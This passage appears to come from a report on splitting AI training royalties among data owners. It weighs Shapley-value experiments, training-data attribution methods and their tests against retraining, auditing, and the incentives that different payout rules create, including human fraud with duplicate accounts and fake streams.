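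They repeated the test with logos from Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. In another test, they compared four sources of training images for photographs of aquarium fish. The formula ranked the sources in the order a person would: aquarium fish, other fish, aquatic mammals, then furniture.

The text experiment used a small language model trained on general web pages, plus five collections from the Pile, a large public body of training text. Two are medical, PubMed Abstracts and PubMed Central. The others are Wikipedia, code from GitHub, and EuroParl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament.

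| Test text | Highest value | Other owners |
|---|---|---|
| Medical abstract | PubMed Abstracts | PubMed Central high, Wikipedia slightly positive, EuroParl negative |
| Medical text from another source | PubMed Abstracts and PubMed Central | Lower |
| European Parliament speech in Swedish | EuroParl | Close to zero |
| Programmers' questions and answers | GitHub | Lower |
| School-style algebra problems | Wikipedia | Very low or negative |

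The negative value for EuroParl means that adding it made the model less likely to write the medical abstract, probably because so much of the collection is not in English. Setting the value to zero means EuroParl's owner owes nothing, which seems sensible, as few people would join a scheme that could charge them for contributing. When one simulated owner held EuroParl as well as legal texts and medical research summaries, the owner's value for the medical abstract rose markedly. An owner with a varied catalogue can therefore earn from more kinds of output.

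Results were less convincing when no owner's data had contributed to an output. The experimenters asked for logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, whose designs were in none of the four owners' data, and the four received nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues regard this as reassuring because no owner got a disproportionate payment. But if the royalty is 30 cents per logo, Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google would each earn about 7 cents from a Coca-Cola logo they didn't contribute to. The shares don't reflect the size of the values, so four owners with a tenth of a bit each get the same shares as four owners with 10 bits each. A practical scheme should make the size of the royalty depend on the total value, or pay nothing when the total is close to zero.

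These tests show that the formula can find the right source when the answer is obvious. That is necessary but far from enough to show that a payment should be 20 cents rather than 10.

### What counts as value

Shapley's theorem takes the value of every group as given. Nobody knows how much money a model trained on half the data would have earned, so the Shapley Royalty Share uses probability, which Wang and colleagues describe as a surrogate for that revenue.

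The surrogate credits wording as much as usefulness. Suppose a customer asks for an explanation of a tax rule, and the model borrows its phrasing from one publisher's guides. Without those guides, the model might have written a different explanation that was just as good. In that case the customer gained nothing from the guides, but the formula still credits the publisher because the exact sentences would have been less likely without them. This may be defensible under copyright, which protects expression and not facts, but it is a doubtful measure of what the data added to the product.

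Rate-setting for music measures value in money instead. In the streaming case, the value to be divided was revenue minus every cost except payments for music, according to the judges' decision (Federal Register, 2019). Economists estimated those costs from company accounts. The method suits a profitable AI developer, but if a developer's revenue does not cover its costs before paying contributors, there is no surplus to divide and contributors would receive nothing.

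### Who is a player

Lichtman, a law professor at UCLA, shows that the result depends strongly on who counts as a participant. In his example, a painter, a decorator and a furniture maker renovate a flat together and add $120 to its value. The job needs all three, so the Shapley value is $40 each. If the job also needs an estate agent, each gets $30. If the painting is done by a lead painter and two assistants, all of them necessary, there are six participants including the agent. Each gets $20, and the painting work earns $60 instead of $30.

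If any one of the three painters could do all the painting, Lichtman values each painter at $10 and each of the other three trades at $30. The correct Shapley values are $2 and $38, and this correction strengthens Lichtman's argument. A painter adds value only by arriving after the three other trades and before both rival painters, which happens in one order in sixty.

A rule for dividing training royalties could treat a newspaper as one player or each of its reporters as a player. A model also needs chips, engineers, and people who grade its answers. *AME* (2026), a framework for dividing revenue from image generators, treats the suppliers of training data and the makers of the underlying model as separate types of contributor at successive stages of production. It also identifies a form of free-riding. If one archive is worth 60, and a weaker one is worth 20 alone but contains nothing the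 first lacks, the weaker archive adds nothing to the finished model. It still gets a Shapley value of 10 because it would have added 20 if it had arrived first.

In the music streaming case, economists disagreed about whom to count as players. Leslie Marx, an economist who testified for the streaming services, treated all of them as one company to offset the market power of the music companies. In one version of the model, the owners of songs and recordings were also a single player, and in another they were two. If a service needs both kinds of owner, splitting them raises their combined share from a half to two thirds. Richard Watt, an economist on the other side, rejected treating the services as one company because averaging over every order already removes an owner's power to hold out for more.

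Lichtman wants the judges to abandon the method, partly because it does not describe a market. Real owners of identical archives would undercut each other until one sold cheaply and the other sold nothing, whereas the Shapley value gives them equal shares. This objection is serious if a regulator claims to be predicting the price that bargaining would produce. It is weaker against a society dividing money it has already collected, because the members can choose a fair division over one that imitates a market. The members would still have to agree on who the players are, and each group has a reason to propose the list that would give it the largest share.

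### The baseline

Subtracting the baseline model's score from every group's score doesn't change any owner's Shapley value, because the subtracted score cancels when the formula compares a model with and without that owner's data. The material the baseline model learned from does matter, because nobody receives a royalty for it.

If a free collection already contained the same material as archives A and B, neither would add anything. C would still add 40 but would receive the entire royalty instead of two fifths. A broad baseline therefore shifts royalties from owners of common material to owners of distinctive work.

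The experiments show how easily a baseline can exclude people. The text test treated general web pages as free material, although most are under copyright, so Wikipedia counted as an owner but bloggers did not. The painting test started from Stable Diffusion, an image generator already trained on about two billion captioned images from the web. Those images almost certainly included many famous paintings by the four artists, so the test measured what extra training on their works added, not their full contribution to the model.

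A law would have to specify whether openly licensed work, such as Wikipedia articles and open-source code, belongs in the baseline. Including it respects its authors' decision to share it and makes the calculation easier, but it also means these authors receive nothing, even if their work is the most useful part of the dataset.

### The developer's share

Wang and colleagues offer two ways to decide how much the developer keeps. The developer can simply choose the figure, or it can be counted as a player without whom no group produces any value, in which case the Shapley formula determines its share.

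With the three archives, the developer's Shapley value is 60, A and B get 10 each and C gets 20. Including the developer also changes the archives' shares relative to one another. If the developer had passed on 40% of the value for division by the original shares, C would have received 16 and A and B 12 each. The change favours C because an owner whose work nobody else can supply has a stronger position against an indispensable partner.

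When the experimenters applied this method to a generated painting in Van Gogh's style and a generated Sprite logo, the developer's share was much larger than any data owner's. But the result assumes that only one company could have trained the model. If two developers could each have trained it on the same data, the archives' combined value would rise from 40 to about 57. Several companies now train models of similar quality, so a formula that treats one developer as indispensable probably overpays it.

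Glinsky and Sokolsky (2024), in *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI*, apply the same theorem and usually get a much larger share for the artist. They treat the artist and the image generator as the players and don't retrain any model. They use CLIP, a model that compares images, to score each player. The artist's score is the picture's similarity to the artist's existing works, and the generator's is its similarity to pictures generated from the same prompt without the artist's name. The two players together score 1. The artist's share is a half plus half of the artist's score minus the generator's.

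For a picture of a woman in the style of the digital artist Alena Aenami, the artist received 74% of the reward and the generator 26%. For a picture from a blend of two models, each adapted to one artist, Pixel Jeff received 51%, Tony Skeor 43% and the generator 6%. The generator received most of the reward for a picture of a burger that mixed two artists' styles, since neither artist had painted anything similar.

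The two approaches differ mainly in the value they assign to an artist's work without the developer. Wang and colleagues assign it none, because no model exists. Glinsky and Sokolsky give the artist credit for existing paintings that already resemble the generated picture, since these need no model. Suppose an artist and a developer together produce something worth $100. If neither could produce anything alone, they get $50 each. If the artist alone could have sold the customer a picture worth $80, the artist gets $90. Glinsky and Sokolsky's assumption fits a customer who would otherwise have commissioned that artist. Wang and colleagues' assumption is closer to the truth for someone making a birthday card in a well-known style, who would probably never have hired anybody.

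An artist can calculate similarity scores without the developer's cooperation, but resemblance does not show that the generator learned from that artist. CLIP also rarely gives two pictures a score near zero, so even an artist unknown to the generator received a small share. Glinsky and Sokolsky therefore added a filter that excludes artists whose style the generator cannot reproduce. The filter agreed with human judgements about 93% of the time. CLIP also tends to score pictures of the same subject as similar, whatever their style, which favours the generator. When a prompt names two artists, the one named first has more influence on the picture and receives more money.

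### Why the method suits a few large owners

Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best under contracts with a few owners, each with enough data to make a clear difference to the model. The main reason is that an exact calculation needs a separate model for every combination of owners, which means 16 models for four owners, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Shortcuts reduce the computation, but each adds error. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), for example, samples only 64 orders.

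The Shapley value is also hard to measure for small owners. Training involves chance, so two models trained on identical data differ slightly. If a novelist's books change the probability of an output by less than this random variation, the novelist's measured value is mostly noise and could easily be negative. The royalty would be tiny anyway. An owner can also distort the result by submitting several copies of the same data, which is easier to police among five companies under contract than among five million individual owners.

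The number of outputs is a smaller obstacle. A developer can calculate shares for a random sample of sales and apply the average to the day's revenue. This works if the price of an output is unrelated to who contributed to it. If hospitals pay ten times as much per answer as students do, a plain average would underpay medical publishers, so the developer would have to weight the sample by price.

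Wang and colleagues suggest combining their scheme with techniques that stop a model from reproducing protected work, for owners with small datasets who cannot or will not negotiate. Those owners would get some protection but no payment. A society could include them by acting as a single player for all its members. India's proposed collecting body, for example, needs a way to divide money among classes of work such as music, film and news. Half a dozen classes would need 64 small test models, which is affordable, though the values they give may differ from those for a large model. Each society would still need one of the simpler payout rules to divide its share among its members.

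An advantage of retrieval is that a system can write an answer again without one of the articles it looked up, and no model has to be retrained. Parallel Web Systems, a start-up run by the former Twitter chief executive Parag Agrawal, launched a payment scheme called Index on this principle in May 2026. Fortune (2026), a paid participant, reports that the first partners include *The Atlantic*, the data provider PitchBook and several independent newsletters. The scheme pays for pages that Parallel's AI agents use when they answer, not for training. A source earns more if it is hard to replace or if the agent's task is valuable.

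Parallel (2026) describes a source's Shapley value as "its marginal contribution" to an agent's work, a phrase that could also mean what the work would lose without that source. For archives A and B, the Shapley value is 30 and the loss from removing either one is 0. If an agent reads the same wire story on two news sites, Shapley payments would split the credit between them, while payments based on the loss from removing each site would give both nothing. A publisher whose stories also appear elsewhere should find out which measure Parallel calculates.

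## Measuring contributions inside large models

Computing an exact Shapley value takes 2^n training runs for *n* owners, or more than a million for 20. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) needed about four days on one high-end graphics processor to train GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. At that speed, the runs for 20 owners would occupy the processor for about 11,500 years, and the leading commercial models are far larger.

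Researchers have found cheaper estimates, but cheaper methods generally agree less well with actual retraining.

### Sampling the orders

In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed Data Shapley, an early shortcut for calculating Shapley values. It averages each contributor's credit over a random sample of the orders in which contributors' data could be added, instead of all of them. Late additions usually change the model's performance little, so the calculation can stop partway through an order and count the rest as zero. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses Data Shapley as a benchmark.

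With 20 owners, sampling 100 random orders takes at most 2,000 training runs instead of a million, but it introduces sampling error. Archives A and B hold the same material and have a Shapley value of 30 each. An estimate from 100 orders would typically be off by about 3, or 10% of the payment, and cutting the error to 1% would take 10,000 orders. Even with shortcuts, researchers have applied this method only to very small models.

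### Keeping score during training

In-Run Data Shapley, the method that Wang, Mittal and colleagues introduced, needs only one training run. At each small step of training, the software takes a batch of texts and works out how to change every parameter to make each text more likely. Apart from a minus sign, this list of changes is the text's *gradient*. If a training text and a later output have similar gradients, a step that teaches the model the text also makes the output more likely. The credit that text *z* earns for output *x* is:

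credit(z, x) ≈ Σ η_t × [ g_t(z) · g_t(x) ]

The sum runs over the steps *t* at which the model trained on *z*. η_t is the step size, g_t is a gradient at that step, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a model had only two parameters and the output's gradient was (3, 1). A text with gradient (2, 1) would score 7, and one with (−1, 3) would score 0. One with (−2, 0) would score −6, because training on it made the output less likely.

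Each training step is so small that the effects of the texts in a batch very nearly add up. If they are treated as adding up exactly, a text contributes the same amount whatever order the texts arrive in, so this simple sum is a Shapley value and there is no need to average over orders. For a single step of GPT-2 training, the error in this approximation was generally below 10%. A more elaborate version brings the error below 4% by allowing for interactions within the batch, so that near-copies share credit.

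The simple version ran almost as fast as ordinary training, and the elaborate one took about twice as long. In a test on GPT-2 small, about 16% of the training texts had negative values. After retraining without these texts, the model reached the same accuracy in about 25% fewer steps, so the values do help identify which texts are useful.

The method is hard to use for royalties because it needs the outputs before training starts, when customers have not bought any yet. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving copies of the partly trained model, called *checkpoints*, and using them to approximate the scores later. Credit also depends on when the model reads a text. General web pages helped with a mathematical passage at the start of training, when the model was learning basic language, but their value soon turned negative and then settled near zero. If copies of an article are in different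 batches, the first one the model reads probably earns more, because the model has more to learn from it.

The original formula also assumes a simple way of updating the parameters, but developers of large models almost always use a method called Adam, which rescales each change according to earlier ones. Ding and colleagues adapted the formula to Adam while keeping 95% of normal training speed. Their scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effect of a single Adam step. However, if a publisher had withheld its catalogue, every later step would have started from a different model, and the formula doesn't account for this.

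Ding and colleagues also calculated Data Shapley values for the same texts under the simple update method and under Adam, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.058. Values for single texts are noisy, so chance may explain some of the disagreement, but the result is a reason not to treat a text's value as a fixed property of the text.

### Influence functions

An *influence function* starts from a finished model and estimates how one of its outputs would change if the developer had trained without a particular text. The formula is similar to the one for In-Run credit:

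influence(z, x) = g(x) · H⁻¹ g(z)

H, the *Hessian*, describes how the training error curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to changes that would sharply raise the error on the rest of the training data. For GPT-2 small, H has about 15 quadrillion entries, so nobody can calculate it in full. EK-FAC approximates it layer by layer, TrackStar also compresses the gradients, and the simplest methods leave H out and compare only the gradients. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied such approximations to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The software has to process the training data again, but it can store the gradients and reuse them for new outputs.

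Influence functions rely on the assumption that training continued until the error could fall no further, which does not hold for large models. They also estimate leave-one-out values, so even a perfect influence function would differ from a Shapley value where texts duplicate one another.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the exact effect on a model's output of slightly increasing or reducing the weight of each training text, without approximating the Hessian. It fixes everything random about training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the texts, and then traces the output backwards through every training step. This takes three to five times as much computation as training the model and must be repeated for each new output.

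A developer can reduce the computing cost by analysing many outputs together. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used a single MAGIC calculation to trace a model's combined performance on a set of biosecurity questions to its training data. A developer could do the same with a month's sample of outputs, which would be enough to divide that month's revenue but not to credit each answer separately.

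### Tests against retraining

The standard accuracy test checks whether the scores predict a model's results after it is retrained without random parts of the training data. For each retrained model, it adds up the scores of the remaining texts, then compares the ranking of these totals with the ranking of the models' actual results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Quirke and colleagues ran this test on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on Wikipedia text, using 50 outputs and 400 retrained models.

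| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Finished model and training data | Processing the training data again | 0.184 |
| EK-FAC | Finished model and training data | Processing the training data again | 0.257 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | A Hessian estimate for each checkpoint | 0.387 |
| MAGIC | The whole training run, in repeatable form | Three to five training runs per output or bundle | 0.983 |

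EK-FAC's score means it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the rankings. MAGIC has the best result so far, and Ilyas and Engstrom found much the same when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model. With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing.

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and was noticeably worse when 20% was removed. Removing a random 1% also differs from removing a publisher's work, because the random 1% usually leaves similar texts behind, while a publisher that withdraws may take everything the model had on a subject. Nobody has yet shown that MAGIC works for the whole training of a large language model.

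Adding up individual scores ignores how groups of data overlap or depend on one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) tested this with twelve groups of training data. Predictions that allowed for interactions between groups had a correlation of 0.164 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.031 for predictions from one score per group. Both correlations are low, but a payout has to be one number per owner. Even a correct Shapley division would not score perfectly on this test. For example, the Shapley values of archives A and C add up to 70, but a model trained on only those two is worth the full 100.

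Chance affects the results too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the variation between models trained on the same data with the variation that came from changing the data. For a small image classifier, chance produced 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of data. For two small language models, the figures were 0.19 and 0.39. If λ is this ratio and the tester averages *R* retrained models for each subset, the correlation that the test reports is:

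measured = true ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

With λ at 3.43, a perfect method would score only about 0.48 against single retrained models and 0.77 against the average of five. With λ at 0.39, as for the GPT-2 model, it would score 0.85 against single models. Noise in the test therefore does not adequately explain the low scores of influence functions on language models.

The same randomness matters for royalties because customers use one particular model, and a publisher's contribution to that model depends partly on the order in which the software read the data. Averaging the contribution over several training runs would be fairer, but a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run will not repeat it to settle royalties.

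### The dispute over language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they mostly do not. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 250 examples, 20 of them harmful, which was enough to make it answer harmful requests. They then used each method to identify the example that had most influenced a harmful answer. The influence functions picked a harmful example at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for *representation similarity*, a simpler method that compares the patterns two texts produce inside the model.

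Li and colleagues attribute the poor performance of influence functions on large language models to approximations of the Hessian, fine-tuning that does not clearly converge, and the focus on parameters instead of behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmless ones, yet it raised the rate of harmful answers from under 1% to 91%. This test is persuasive because fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the model safe. Other tests in the paper are weaker evidence about cause because they assume, for example, that sentences expressing the same emotion must be the most influential.

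Later work casts doubt on representation similarity as a replacement. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) found that earlier methods of this type agreed poorly with retraining, and that training the representations specifically for attribution improved the results.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a four-billion-parameter model invented facts, so that only their documents could be the source. In one task, the model learned made-up functions that always return the same value. When a single document taught each fact, EK-FAC found about 70% of the right documents, but when 50 documents did, it found 45%. TRAK, another gradient method, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Representation similarity did badly throughout. Some of the decline may correctly reflect the effect of removing a document,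 since removing one of 50 that teach the same fact changes very little, but a payment scheme has to credit all 50.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to two fixable details. The evidence for a fact is usually in a few words, and standard methods dilute it by averaging over the whole document. The usual formula also gives almost no weight to words that the model already predicts confidently, which are often the ones that contain the fact. Correcting both raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one case, a method that simply compares gradients rose from 1% to 100%. The change in formula also improved results on an outside benchmark that used retraining, by a factor of up to 4.9.

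In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of influence functions on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They removed every sentence containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, retrained the model to confirm that it lost the ability, and then checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. Their models learned from up to 5.6 billion tokens (word fragments), far fewer than commercial models use. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten sentences ranked most influential contained the pattern. For facts, the best figure was 35%.

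Many of the wrongly credited sentences were related to the fact. For example, if a model trained on Wikipedia knew that Paris is the capital of France, a typical method would mostly credit sentences that mentioned only Paris or only France. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as a place name followed by a date, because the scoring method gives extra weight to very short texts. A royalty based on those scores would overpay publishers of lists and datelines. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to unfair compensation.

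Their results also indicate that no single author deserves the credit for some of the facts a model learns, even in principle, and better formulas would not solve this problem. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its data supported. The experimenters removed the sentences linking the two names in each fact, along with many that mentioned only one of the names, and retrained the model. It still got roughly three in five of those facts right. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, but others must have come from indirect evidence scattered across many texts.

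### Resemblance and cause

An output can resemble a work that did not influence it. A music generator may produce a ballad that sounds like an obscure song it never trained on, because both follow a common pattern. It may also learn a chord progression from a song and use it in a track that sounds nothing like the original. A scheme that pays for resemblance would pay the first songwriter instead of the second, whose song contributed to the output.

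Wang, Mittal and colleagues compared ways of measuring contribution using a Wikipedia passage about a musician. They had another AI model write new passages, ranging from close copies to a story on a similar topic, and used each method to rank the original among about 320,000 training texts. Word matching, which looks for shared distinctive words, ranked the original first or close to first for every paraphrase. For the story, word matching ranked it around 20,900th and In-Run Data Shapley around 140th. They argue that some owners therefore deserve royalties even when an output looks nothing like their work.

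That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The test shows that the method links the two texts, but it does not include retraining without the passage, so it does not show that the passage caused the model to write such stories. Ding and colleagues ran a similar test with a smaller model and about 1,000 training texts, and got very different results. For a passage partly identical to the original, the older version of In-Run Data Shapley ranked the source 166th on average, and their Adam version ranked it third or fourth.

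Resemblance can still justify a payment. A track that sounds like a songwriter's work may cost the songwriter a sale, whether or not the generator trained on that work. Such a payment makes sense as compensation for competition, much like Senftleben's proposed levy on outputs, but calling it a share of what the songwriter contributed is misleading.

### Attribution services in music and search

Sureel supplies the attribution software for STIM's AI licence, and SOCAN's partner is Musical AI. If the developer gives such software only the finished track and a catalogue of songs, it can measure resemblance but not cause. To measure how much a song influenced the track, it needs the model's gradients or checkpoints, or the chance to retrain the model. A society should ask what access its supplier has before telling members that they are being paid for influence.

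None of the retraining tests above covers a commercial product, so they don't show whether these services are accurate. Sindlinger and colleagues' design would work well for testing one. A developer could train a small music generator with and without one label's catalogue, find the outputs that change, and check whether the service credits that label for them. The original study took about 1,730 hours of processor time in total, which a music society could afford.

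A source's effect on an answer is much easier to measure in AI search than in model training. Besides Parallel's Index, the American company ProRata shares revenue from AI answers with publishers according to how much their articles contributed. If an answer draws on ten pages, an exact Shapley calculation requires generating 1,024 answers, one for each combination of pages, whereas the same calculation for ten training sources requires training 1,024 models. Comparing the answer's wording with each page would take less computation, but it would measure resemblance rather than influence.

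Search services also have to account for what the model already knows. If the model can answer just as well without a newspaper's article because it learned the same facts in training, the newspaper earns nothing for the article under a strict causal test. The people who wrote the training texts earn nothing either, because the service pays only for pages it looks up.

### Auditing the numbers

A developer that calculates its own royalties has a financial interest in the result, and small technical choices can greatly change the payments. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the document that taught the model an answer ranked 582nd out of 1,000 under the standard formula and first under their alternative. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) argues that the results also depend on which layers of the model the software examines. A licence should therefore specify the method before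 anyone knows which owners it favours.

Someone then has to check that the developer applied the agreed method to the real model and data. The more accurate methods need more access. MAGIC needs a repeatable record of training, and SOURCE needs checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues point out that even for models such as Llama, whose final parameters anyone can download, outsiders can use these methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves. Developers are unlikely to hand their checkpoints to a society whose members may be suing them.

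An auditor could work on the developer's computers and take away only the calculated shares. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset and of each checkpoint as training proceeds, so that it could not swap them later without being detected. The auditor would choose a few stretches of training at random, repeat them, and compare the results with the fingerprints. If there were 1,000 equal stretches, repeating five would take about 0.5% of the original computation. The comparison works only if the computers reproduce their arithmetic exactly, which takes deliberate effort on a large system.

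A collective management society could test an attribution method without the developer revealing anything about the model. It could put invented facts or songs into the licensed data, as Yu and colleagues did in their benchmark, and check that the scores credit the right source. But the test covers only distinctive material, so it can't show whether the method divides credit sensibly among a hundred similar reports of the same football match.

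Another check is to retrain small models. Vary and colleagues estimated the effect of chance and corrected for it, which let them match the accuracy of the usual five retrained models per subset with a half to a fifth as many retrainings overall. But Sindlinger and colleagues found that accuracy for one grammatical pattern fell markedly as the training data grew, so a method that passes on a small model may fail on a large one.

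### Large catalogues and single authors

Before anyone uses these numbers to pay people, a second training run should give roughly the same shares, an outsider should be able to check them without receiving the model, and the typical error should be much smaller than the payment.

Suppose a royalty fund holds £10 million, and shares measured by retraining are typically off by a tenth of a percentage point, or £10,000. For a publisher with a 5% share, worth £500,000, that is an error of 2%. For a novelist who contributed one millionth of the value and is due £10, the error is 1,000 times the payment. The error doesn't shrink with the owner's share because it comes from random differences between training runs. Averaging over more runs reduces it only with the square root of their number, so reducing it to £10 would take a million runs.

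For a handful of large catalogues, present methods come close to meeting the standard. A developer and eight record labels could train 256 small models, and an auditor could repeat some of them, although the shares might differ for the full-sized model. Fine-tuning suits these methods better, for example when a company adapts a music generator to the catalogues of a few labels. The company controls the whole process and can save every checkpoint, and MAGIC has almost perfectly predicted the effects of removing small amounts of data.

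Chaimanowong likewise considers Data Shapley practical only among a few major data providers, and notes that there is little agreement on how to turn scores into money. The parties would therefore still have to negotiate payments even if the scores were precise.

No current method is good enough to decide what individual authors should be paid. Influence function estimates agree too weakly with the results of retraining, and MAGIC takes too much computation to apply to the whole training of a large model. Many random errors should cancel out across a big publisher's millions of texts, but not across a novelist's ten books. A bias towards short texts would not cancel out for either. For now, individual authors need a collective management society to claim a share on their behalf.

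In-Run Data Shapley is the most promising method for measuring contributions inside large models because it scores every training text with little extra computation. A developer could test its stability by training a medium-sized model twice on the same data in a different order and publishing how much each author's total score changed. If a typical author's share doubled or halved between runs, the scores would be too unstable to use for calculating royalties.

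## What different payout rules encourage people to produce

A payout rule that measures past contributions accurately can still encourage the wrong new work, because contributors will do more of whatever raises their share. Their incentive depends mainly on what they earn from making one more article, picture or song.

The three archives show how the rules differ. A and B hold the same material, worth 60 to the model, and C holds different material worth 40. Suppose A and B have 10 works each, C has 5, and a developer pays a fixed 100 a year into a pool.

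### The payment for one more work

A flat sum gives each archive 33, so producing more or better work earns nothing extra. The rule rewards people for qualifying as contributors, which encourages a first work much more than a tenth. Someone who qualifies and then stops writing receives the same amount as someone who continues. However, it leaves writers free to choose their subjects, and a guaranteed income may let some of them give up a second job.

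Payment per work gives A and B 40 each and C 20. If A adds 25 machine-made works, it holds 35 of the 50 works in the pool and receives 70, while B falls to 20 and C to 10. B and C can defend themselves by doing the same. If all three add 25, A and B get 35 each and C gets 30, which is close to a flat sum. Three quarters of the works in the pool are then machine-made.

The rule favours cheap work even when nobody intends to cheat. Starting from 10 works, one more article raises A's payment by 2.3. A will not write an article that costs 3, however good it is, but will add a page that costs 0.01 to generate. The society could pay for at most 10 works per archive, so A would earn nothing from its extra pages. C would then add five works of any quality to reach the limit, and the payments would again be 33 each.

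Payment by audience divides the money according to how many people read each archive. If A has 50% of the readers, B 30% and C 20%, the payments are 50, 30 and 20. A earns nothing by adding pages that nobody reads, unless it can fake the readers. But A earns more by taking ten of B's readers than by finding ten new ones, so it has a reason to publish another article on whatever is already popular. A developer may learn more from the only report on a small town's water supply, but that report earns little if only 200 people read it.

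Paying by measured contribution, using the Shapley value, gives A and B 30 each and C 40. Machine-made pages that don't improve the model earn nothing. If A writes something new that adds 20 to the model's value, its Shapley value rises by 20, but its payment rises by only about 12 because the fixed pool of 100 is now divided across a total value of 120.

The Shapley value also rewards A for moving into C's subject. If A produces its own version of C's material, the two share the credit for it, so A rises to 50 and C falls to 20. A gains as much as it would by adding 20 of new value, although the model has not improved. The leave-one-out rule gives better incentives because it pays each archive what the model would lose without it. A would receive 20 for adding the new value and nothing for the imitation. But C's payment would drop from 40 to nothing once A produced its own version, so a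 specialist who depended on these payments would have a very insecure income.

| Rule | Payments to A, B and C | After A adds 25 machine-made works | After A registers its archive under a second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 50, 25, 25 |
| Per work | 40, 40, 20 | 70, 20, 10 | 57, 29, 14 |
| Audience | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
| Shapley value | 30, 30, 40 | 30, 30, 40 | 40, 20, 40 |

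The table assumes that nobody reads the machine-made works and that the model learns nothing from them.

### Copies and second names

When A registers its archive under a second name, three sellers appear to hold the same material. Each arrives before the other two in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 20. A collects 40 of the 60 and B gets 20. With five names, A would collect 50 and B would get 10.

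*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes the simplest case, in which two identical sellers each get half the payout under Shapley valuation until one copies its data and gets two thirds. It concludes that Shapley's idea of fairness is inadequate for goods that anyone can copy for free. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves more generally that if additional data adds less and less value and a copy adds none, an owner who copies its data and poses as two sellers never loses and can gain.

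*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) uses a real classifier to show how a party can raise its Shapley value by submitting copies of its data under extra names. One party supplied images of the digits 0 and 8, another supplied images of 2 and 8, and the model had to recognise all three digits. As the second party added copies under up to four further names, its combined Shapley value rose and the first party's fell. When a redesigned measure of value replaced the model's accuracy, the two parties' payments stayed equal however many copies there were.

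Another defence is the Banzhaf value, which averages an owner's contribution over every possible group of other owners instead of every order in which the owners could join. It gives the three archives 30, 30 and 40, the same as the Shapley value. After A registers a second time, A's two names get 15 each, B gets 15 and C gets 40. A gains nothing from the copy, but B loses half its payment and 15 of the pool is unspent. If the society scales the payments up to spend the whole 100, A receives about 35, which is more than the 30 it received before copying.

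A society could instead pay owners less the more closely their data resembles other owners' data. B would then lose money because of A's copy, and a rival could deliberately cut B's payment by uploading B's articles.

Merging matching works before dividing the money is more practical. Software finds exact copies easily, but an AI model can reword an archive so that it no longer matches the original. The reworded copy adds almost nothing to training, but it still earns credit because the Shapley value averages over every order in which works could be added, and in some orders the copy comes before the original. Checking who is behind each name is therefore more useful than comparing texts, though it is hard on an open platform, where creating a new account takes a minute.

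### Padding in music streaming

Streaming services mostly divide royalties by each track's share of plays, and fraudsters have exploited this rule with machine-made work. Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, set up thousands of accounts that played his own tracks continuously between 2017 and 2024. Services would have noticed a sudden jump in plays for a single song, so he used AI to make hundreds of thousands of tracks and spread the plays among them. A billion plays over 200,000 tracks is only 5,000 each. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the accounts played the tracks billions of times and earned him more than $8 million. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison in October 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026).

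The French streaming service Deezer shows how much padding an open platform can attract. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* ("Deezer starts deleting AI music used for fraud", 2026) reports that Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These made up more than half of all new uploads on the busiest days of June 2026, but AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays. Deezer believes up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, and it pays no royalties on the plays it identifies as fake.

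If Deezer paid a fixed amount for every upload, machine-made tracks would receive more than half the money on such a day. If it paid by plays, they would receive at most 3%, and perhaps less than 0.5% once Deezer had removed the fake plays. Paying by audience is a much better defence against padding than paying per work, provided somebody checks whether the audience is real. A society that divided training royalties by page views would need the same checks, because software can visit a web page as easily as play a song.

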